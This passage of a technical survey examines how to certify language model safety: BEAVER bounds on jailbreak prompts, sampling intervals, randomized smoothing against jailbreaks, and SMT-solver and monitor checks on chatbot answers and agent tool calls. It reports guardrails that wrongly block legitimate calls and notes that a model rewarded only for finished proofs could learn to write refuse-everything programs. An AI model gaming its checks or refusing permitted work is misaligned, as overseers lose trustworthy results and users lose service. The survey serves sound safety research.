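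For comparison, a second verifier sampled whole responses and added the exact probability of each new one to the good or bad total. The number of prompts BEAVER certified as risky was 7.6 times the sampler's on toxicity, 1.2 times on code, and about equal on privacy. BEAVER needed fewer runs of the model on all three tasks. Part of its lead on toxicity probably comes from the shortcut of counting every continuation of a toxic beginning as bad, while the sampler counts only the exact response it drew.

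### How often a prompt can be certified safe

BEAVER certified 43% of the privacy cases as safe, but only 14% of the code cases and 15% of the toxicity cases. These shares might be higher for ordinary prompts than for these jailbreaks. "Safe" is a weak term here, though, since the model may still break the rule in one response out of ten.

A stricter threshold would be harder to reach. To save time and memory, BEAVER follows at most 500 next tokens from each branch and never explores the rest. The unexplored tokens held an average of 2.4% of the probability on code and 1.8% on toxicity. For many prompts, that alone would rule out a proof that the model obeys the rule 99% of the time.

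The main difficulty is that a model can say the same harmless thing in a huge number of ways. Wadhwa and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, by sampling the reasoning and applying BEAVER to the answer that follows it. On toxicity, 301 of one model's sampled reasoning texts ended with a decision to refuse, yet BEAVER could certify only one of the answers as safe, because the refusals had too many possible wordings, each with a tiny probability.

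Longer responses make this worse. If every token has a probability of at most 0.9, any response of 66 or more tokens has a probability below 0.001, the tolerance for code and toxicity. BEAVER would then stop before confirming any response that long as good. It could still confirm bad ones, because the shortcut works on short beginnings, so long responses are easier to certify as risky than as safe.

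The number of open prompts falls slowly as computing time increases. For Qwen3-4B on code, Wadhwa and colleagues lowered the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001, which took 28 times as many runs and reduced the open prompts from 176 to 99. On toxicity, 50 times as many runs reduced them from 118 to 95.

Restricting how the model samples helps much more. The main experiments used a temperature of 1, which means that the model picks each token with exactly the probability it calculated. Lower temperatures favor the likeliest tokens, so fewer responses share the probability. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

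| Sampling | Code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 103 / 53 / 144 | 52 / 144 / 104 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 98 / 148 / 54 | 44 / 203 / 53 |
| Temperature 0.7, rare tokens excluded | 102 / 189 / 9 | 45 / 234 / 21 |
| Always the likeliest token | 85 / 215 / 0 | 31 / 269 / 0 |

A company that controls its own servers could lock such a setting and certify far more prompts as safe. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can raise the temperature again, and the certificate no longer applies.

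### What the certificate covers

BEAVER needs the model's next-token probabilities, so the model's developer can use it, but outsiders who can reach the model only through a company's interface can't.

Every certificate also depends on how its oracle classifies responses. If Detoxify misses an insult, BEAVER counts the response as good. In an earlier test with 318 prompts, raising Detoxify's threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 cut the number of risky prompts for one model from 243 to 201. The privacy oracle may instead overcount violations. Some email addresses follow an obvious pattern, so a model could guess one from the person's name, and the oracle would count the guess as a leak. Because of the length limit, the toxicity oracle accepts a response that turns toxic only after the 32nd token.

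The reasoning experiment shows that the result can depend heavily on which text the oracle checks. In 164 cases, one of the two models drafted code in its reasoning that the scanner accepted, but BEAVER certified the final answer as risky in 80 of them. In the cases Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft had stopped before the insecure line, so a person who checked only the reasoning would have missed the problem.

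Finally, each interval applies to one exact prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that even an innocent rewording can change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude.

### Guarantees from sampling

A developer who accepts a small risk of error can avoid the problem of many wordings altogether. The developer samples n responses, counts the harmful ones and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of harm. At 95% confidence, the method produces an interval that contains the true probability in at least 95% of repetitions. If none of the n responses is harmful, the upper end is

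1 − 0.025^(1/n)

With 1,000 harmless responses, the upper end is about 0.37%. The length of the responses and the variety in their wording don't affect this figure. To lower the upper end to one in a million, the developer would need about 3.7 million harmless responses.

BEAVER's 7.6-fold advantage is large only for users who need certainty. The competing method also had to give certain bounds, so each sampled response counted only for its own tiny probability. On toxicity, its budget allowed about 78 full-length responses per prompt. If half of them were toxic, a Clopper–Pearson interval would put the probability of a toxic response at 38% or more with 95% confidence, easily enough to call the prompt risky.

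BEAVER's intervals have no confidence level, but they depend on the computed probabilities, which can vary slightly on a busy server. Two identical runs gave different verdicts for three to six of 300 prompts.

Neither approach handles very rare harm well. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. To measure such rare failures, they sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correct for the difference in probabilities between the two versions. This requires 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model directly, but it only gives an estimate, not a guaranteed bound.

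*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that a model responds harmfully to a prompt, but no guaranteed upper bound. The method searches the tree of responses for harmful ones, guided by a direction in the model's activations that is associated with harm. The total probability of the harmful responses it finds is the lower bound, which is certain, like BEAVER's bounds. In one test the bound was 0.0000006, while sampling with the same budget found nothing harmful and showed only, with 95% confidence, that the probability was below 4.9%. Such a result proves that the model is not perfectly safe on that prompt, but the method can never prove that a prompt is safe.

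BEAVER's upper bound on P implies the same kind of statement. Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with the method of Nazeri and colleagues for two models on two tasks, using 50 prompts for each combination and the same budget for each prompt. BEAVER certified more prompts as risky in all four comparisons, and the largest gap was 47 to 20. But Wadhwa and colleagues used their own implementation of the other method and a threshold of 10%, while Nazeri and colleagues designed that method for much rarer harm.

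### From one prompt to a collection

Sampling can also extend BEAVER's certificates from single prompts to a whole collection. For each task, Wadhwa and colleagues combined each of 32 to 50 requests with 100 to 200 jailbreak texts, which gave 4,096 to 10,000 prompts. They drew the 300 test prompts at random from this collection, so the number BEAVER certified as risky gives a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of the whole collection that it would certify as risky.

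For every model, at least 42% of the privacy prompts and 27% of the code prompts are risky, with 95% confidence. For toxicity, the lower limit ranges from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma-3-12B. These are only lower limits on the true share of risky prompts, because some of the open prompts may be risky too.

A developer could certify the share of safe prompts in the same way. But even if BEAVER certified all 300 sampled prompts as safe, up to 1.2% of the collection might still be unsafe, at the same confidence. An attacker would look for those prompts, and could also write one that isn't in the collection.

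### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is a statistical method that does cover attacks, at least within a limited distance. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier and build a new one. The new classifier adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the original on each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, this answer stays the same for every change to the input smaller than

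R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the most common answer, p₂ is an upper bound on the probability of any other answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels.

With two classes, the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p₁). For σ = 0.5, R is 0.64 when p₁ = 0.9 and 1.16 when p₁ = 0.99. The proof uses the worst possible classifier with the given p₁. A change of size d to the input lowers that classifier's probability of the original answer to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d < R. This bound depends on the classifier only through p₁, so the method works for networks of any size.

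Nobody can calculate p₁ exactly for a large network, so the developer estimates it from samples, and the guarantee holds only at a chosen confidence level. Even if the classifier gives the same answer for all of 100,000 noisy copies, R is only about 3.8σ at 99.9% confidence. More noise would increase R, but it makes the images harder to recognize. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues used a classifier that was 67% accurate on unaltered images and certified correct answers for 49% of the images at a radius of 0.5. At a radius of 3, they certified 12%, with a classifier that was 44% accurate on unaltered images.

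The guarantee also applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, so a developer has to deploy the smoothed version and run the model many times per answer. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) add in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* that the smoothed version's accuracy depends on how well the original model handles altered inputs, so smoothing can't fix a model that handles them badly.

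*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to models that answer questions about images. The researchers add noise to the image, leave the text unchanged, and use an oracle to sort the answers into harmful and harmless. If most answers are harmless, the method guarantees, at a chosen confidence level, that no small change to the image can make most of them harmful. The researchers also prove that this guarantee still holds when the oracle makes mistakes, provided the oracle is wrong less than half the time.

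That proof assumes that the oracle is equally likely to err in either direction. Suppose 80% of the answers are harmless, and the oracle labels a quarter of the harmful ones harmless but makes no errors in the other direction. It would label 85% of the answers harmless, and the certified radius would be too large, even though only 5% of the labels are wrong.

Text poses a more basic problem, because no one can add a little Gaussian noise to a word, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out. A defense called SmoothLLM instead changes random characters in the prompt and combines the responses. Its certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once k or more of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that the success rate of real jailbreaks declines gradually as more characters change, instead of dropping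 to zero. The paper therefore assumes only that such a jailbreak fails with at least a certain probability. Researchers have to estimate that probability from known attacks, so the certificate may not hold for a new kind of jailbreak.

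## Checking a model's outputs against written rules with an SMT solver

A company that runs a chatbot or an agent can also check each output before anyone acts on it. If someone has written the rules as logic, and the output uses the same variables, an SMT solver can decide whether the output is consistent with the rules. The solver receives only the rules and a few facts, so the query is no harder for a frontier model's output than for a small model's.

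### A refund rule as a query

Suppose a shop's rule is "a refund is allowed within 30 days with a receipt". A customer bought a kettle 45 days ago, still has the receipt and asks for a refund. The chatbot answers yes. Three variables are enough to check this answer:

- Rule: refund is true if and only if days ≤ 30 and receipt is true
- Facts from the question: days = 45, receipt = true
- Claim from the answer: refund = true

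The rule and the claim together require days ≤ 30, which contradicts days = 45. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", which proves that the answer breaks the rule.

To approve an answer, the solver has to run the opposite query and show that the claim can't be false. The two queries together give four possible verdicts:

| Facts | Claim | Can it be true? | Can it be false? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
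| 45 days, receipt | Refund | No | Yes | Invalid |
| 10 days, receipt | Refund | Yes | No | Valid |
| 10 days, receipt not mentioned | Refund | Yes | Yes | Satisfiable |
| 45 days, refund allowed | Receipt needed | No | No | Impossible, since the facts contradict the rule |

The words "if and only if" are essential. If the formula allowed refunds within 30 days but did not forbid later ones, the kettle answer would come out as "satisfiable" instead of "invalid". People leave this "only" unstated in ordinary English. In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, Winston, Winston and Just (2026) used Amazon's tool to translate an airline's policy, and the resulting formula allowed cancellations within 24 hours of booking but did not forbid later ones.

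### Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock

That tool is part of Automated Reasoning checks, a service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. The service also uses the four verdicts above. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, language models turn a policy document into variables and logical rules, which the customer can review and test. For each question and answer, several language models then independently translate the text into facts and claims, and an SMT solver checks the claims against the rules.

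Three more verdicts cover failures before the solver's check, when the translations disagree, the text does not fit the policy's variables, or the input is too complex.

A "valid" verdict covers only what the variables can express. In AWS's example, a student uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. The claim can pass if no variable records whether the note is fake. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service also only returns findings and doesn't block anything, so the customer's software must handle them.

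The solver is most useful where several rules interact. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) gives the example of a senior with $35.40 who wants to visit a park in the low season. With the senior discount, a processing fee and tax, admission costs $35.75, so a chatbot says $35.40 is not enough. But buying discounted credits first lowers the cost to $35.34. The solver found this case, while two Claude models judged the chatbot's answer correct.

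An and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, tested the service three times on each of 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents. They created most of the wrong answers by altering correct ones, for instance by removing a condition. They use "soundness" to mean the percentage of all decisions that are not wrong approvals.

| Method | Soundness | Wrong approvals | Correct answers approved | Approvals that were right |
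|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, three translations must agree | 99.4% | 10 | 14.9% | 94.4% |
| Solver, one translation | 98.4% | 27 | 28.0% | 92.2% |
| Three language-model judges must agree | 98.2% | 30 | 32.4% | 92.4% |
| One language-model judge with extended reasoning | 97.1% | 49 | 55.0% | 92.7% |

A checker that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%, so the last two columns are more informative. Even in the strictest setting, about one approval in 18 was wrong. A single language model without a solver was nearly as reliable when it approved an answer, and it approved almost four times as many correct answers. AWS advertises up to 99% verification accuracy, which matches the soundness figure, but only 42.4% of all decisions were right.

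An and colleagues argue that rejecting an answer does little harm, because the chatbot can revise it using the solver's feedback. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers that the service classified as valid from 9% to 46%. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

### Errors in translation

The solver's step is exact, so a wrong approval means that a language model mistranslated the policy or the answer. Comparing several translations of the answer can catch errors in them, but not an error that they all share. In the test above, it cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10 but also cut correct ones from 317 to 169. It can't catch a mistranslated policy, because every translation of the answer is checked against the same rules. If the shop's rule had been mistranslated as "within 60 days", three perfect translations of the kettle question would agree,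 and the solver would approve the refund.

Human review can correct the rules. An and colleagues compared two versions of Ryanair's refund policy on 62 test cases. The unreviewed version approved 11 of the 44 correct answers and 2 of the 18 wrong ones. After several person-hours of review, it approved 20 correct answers and no wrong ones. With only 18 wrong answers in the test, however, the true rate of approving wrong answers could still be as high as 19% by the Clopper–Pearson formula. The reviewers had also used some of the test cases while revising the rules.

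Part of the reviewers' work was interpreting the policy. It says a passenger may be refunded for a delay of at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether someone who flew anyway qualifies. No translator can get such a sentence right until the airline decides what it means. Ambiguity also makes translation benchmarks hard to interpret. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), a system that compares the output of several translators, reached 96.4% and 100% accuracy on its two strictest datasets, but its developers had first removed 48% of the benchmark data, citing ambiguities and inconsistencies.

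*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes automatic checks for rules that contradict each other or have no effect. A 60-day limit passes both checks because it conflicts only with the original text. That system uses a language model to compare the rules with the text. *FOL-Proof* (2026) surveys other systems that translate the formula back into English and compare the result with the original, which could reveal the wrong number.

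### Checking an agent's tool calls

An agent acts by calling tools, such as one that cancels a reservation, so the solver can check each call before it runs. Winston and colleagues tested this on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy. For each proposed call, a language model extracts the relevant facts from the conversation, and the SMT solver Z3 checks them against the policy. If the call breaks a rule, the agent gets an explanation and up to three more attempts.

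With the checker, 29% of the calls that changed data were invalid, compared with about half without it. The agent also made fewer correct calls, although its overall success rate rose slightly.

Some of the remaining errors may occur because the checker permits a call whenever some values of the unknown facts would make it legal. In the shop example, it would permit a refund for a customer who never mentioned a receipt, because the refund would be legal if the customer had one. AWS's service would return "satisfiable" for the same case and not approve it. This stricter approach prevents more violations but also blocks more legitimate requests.

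He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, use the solver earlier. Their agent first writes a complete plan, including what to do for each possible tool result. Dafny, a program verifier built on Z3, then tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys the policy. One airline rule, for instance, requires that

for every cancellation, an earlier check of the same reservation returned "no flights flown"

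If any path in a plan cancels without this check, Dafny rejects the plan and the agent tries again. The agent can still depart from a verified plan, so a monitor also checks each call as it happens. The monitor doesn't need a solver, because all the values are known by then and it can evaluate the rule directly.

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks and found no violations. Adding its parts one at a time on the airline tasks, with GPT-5.4-mini, shows where this result comes from:

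| Version | Violations | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% |
| Verified plan | 10 | 46% |
| Verified plan with reusable, pre-verified parts | 12 | 50% |
| The same, with the monitor | 0 | 60% |

The monitor eliminated the violations, while the proofs alone left most of them in place. The monitor's score of zero was almost guaranteed, because He and colleagues counted violations with the same formulas that the monitor enforces. If a formula misstates the policy, the monitor permits the forbidden call and the count omits it. The researchers corrected some misstated rules and added missing ones while auditing the results.

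The benchmark's own measure of task success is more independent. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best alternative. In a repeated test with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer planning attempts, Soteria scored 50.8% and the best competing monitor 48.0%, a difference within the margin of error.

Completion rates also indirectly measure wrong refusals. On 43 tasks involving files and terminals, Opus completed 30.2% without a guardrail and 18.6% with Soteria enforcing the rules. But only 11.6% of the unguarded runs both completed the task and followed the rules. Planning typically added 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per turn on the airline tasks, depending on the model, and occasionally almost 8 seconds.

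*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) checks calls against a written policy without a solver. A language model extracts rules from the policy, a program removes or repairs defective ones, and the remaining rules permit or block each call within microseconds. On the airline tasks, the share of data-changing calls that violated the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%.

Thirty-seven percent of the rules the language model extracted for the airline were defective. One common mistake was a rule that blocked every tool, including the login tools, until the customer had logged in. Another rule, in a domain used for development, blocked 95.9% of the relevant calls in runs that had completed their task correctly. Yu and colleagues found this rule by replaying old conversations, an easy way to check for wrongly blocked calls before a rule goes into use.

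### World models and guaranteed safe AI

The proofs about Soteria's plans also assume that the tools behave as described, for example that the cancellation tool cancels the right reservation. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) extends this approach to AI systems that act in the physical world. Its proposal has three parts:

- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its environment
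- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model

Critics object mainly to the world model. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and even if they did, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough to prove much about the real world. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk about such proposals, says that some of them require biological knowledge comparable to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

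The proposal's answer is that a world model needs only the detail that the specification calls for, and that it can deliberately overestimate the range of things that might happen. For example, to prove that a drug pump never delivers more than 5 milliliters an hour, a verifier needs a model of the motor, which can allow for the motor running up to 10% too fast. Proving that the drug never harms the patient requires a model of the body. Overestimating doesn't help there, because a model that allowed for every conceivable reaction would include harm at any dose.

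The reply therefore works for limits on what a machine does, but much less well for the consequences people care about. Even the pump's 10% margin is an assumption that engineers must support with measurements. In the VerticalCAS benchmark, the same collision-avoidance networks passed or failed depending on how the verifier assumed the pilot would respond.

Proponents of formal methods also reply that the methods' limited use so far is a poor guide to their future use, because AI is getting better at mathematics and defenders will face more capable attackers. This is a good answer to the objection that proofs take too much work, but it doesn't provide the missing biological knowledge.

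The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed its *Safeguarded AI* programme with £59 million. The programme originally aimed to build tools for world models, specifications and proof certificates, along with specialized AI to use them. David Dalrymple, the proposal's lead author, was the programme's first director. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that the agency had cancelled the main competition for the specialized AI because he expected general frontier models to acquire many of the same abilities soon anyway.

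The programme has since moved toward software and hardware. Nora Ammann took over as director in 2026, and ARIA expects the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA says it is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade systems, including code that runs on millions of Android devices. Dalrymple gave faster feedback and earlier impact as reasons for the change. World models are also easier to write in these areas, because engineers designed the systems and documented how they should behave. "Formal Verification is Overrated" also supports AI-built verified software, but argues that it is no substitute for work on AI safety.

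### Cheaper proofs and the specification

AI can reduce the work of writing proofs without making them less trustworthy. As with solver certificates, a small, trusted program checks the proof, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote it. Dalrymple adds that proofs are harder to game than tests because a proof has to cover every case.

The specification still has to be right. *interwhen* (2026) has a language model write a specification for each policy rule, then a checking program with a machine-checked proof that the program matches the specification. If the model wrote "within 60 days" in the specification, the proof would still succeed and the program would approve the kettle refund. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) presents a method for proving ordinary programs correct and acknowledges a similar gap, because nobody has formally verified all of the method's translations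 or its description of the program's environment.

A specification can also match the written rules but be too weak. For example, a program that refuses every refund satisfies a rule against refunds after 30 days. If developers reward a model only for finished proofs, it could learn to write such programs.

When proofs take little effort, people can spend more of their time on the specification. The airline policy needed only 24 formulas, which He and colleagues wrote and checked in a few hours. People who don't read logic can review examples instead. A shop manager, for instance, can tell at once whether to refund a purchase made 30 days ago, one made 31 days ago or one without a receipt.
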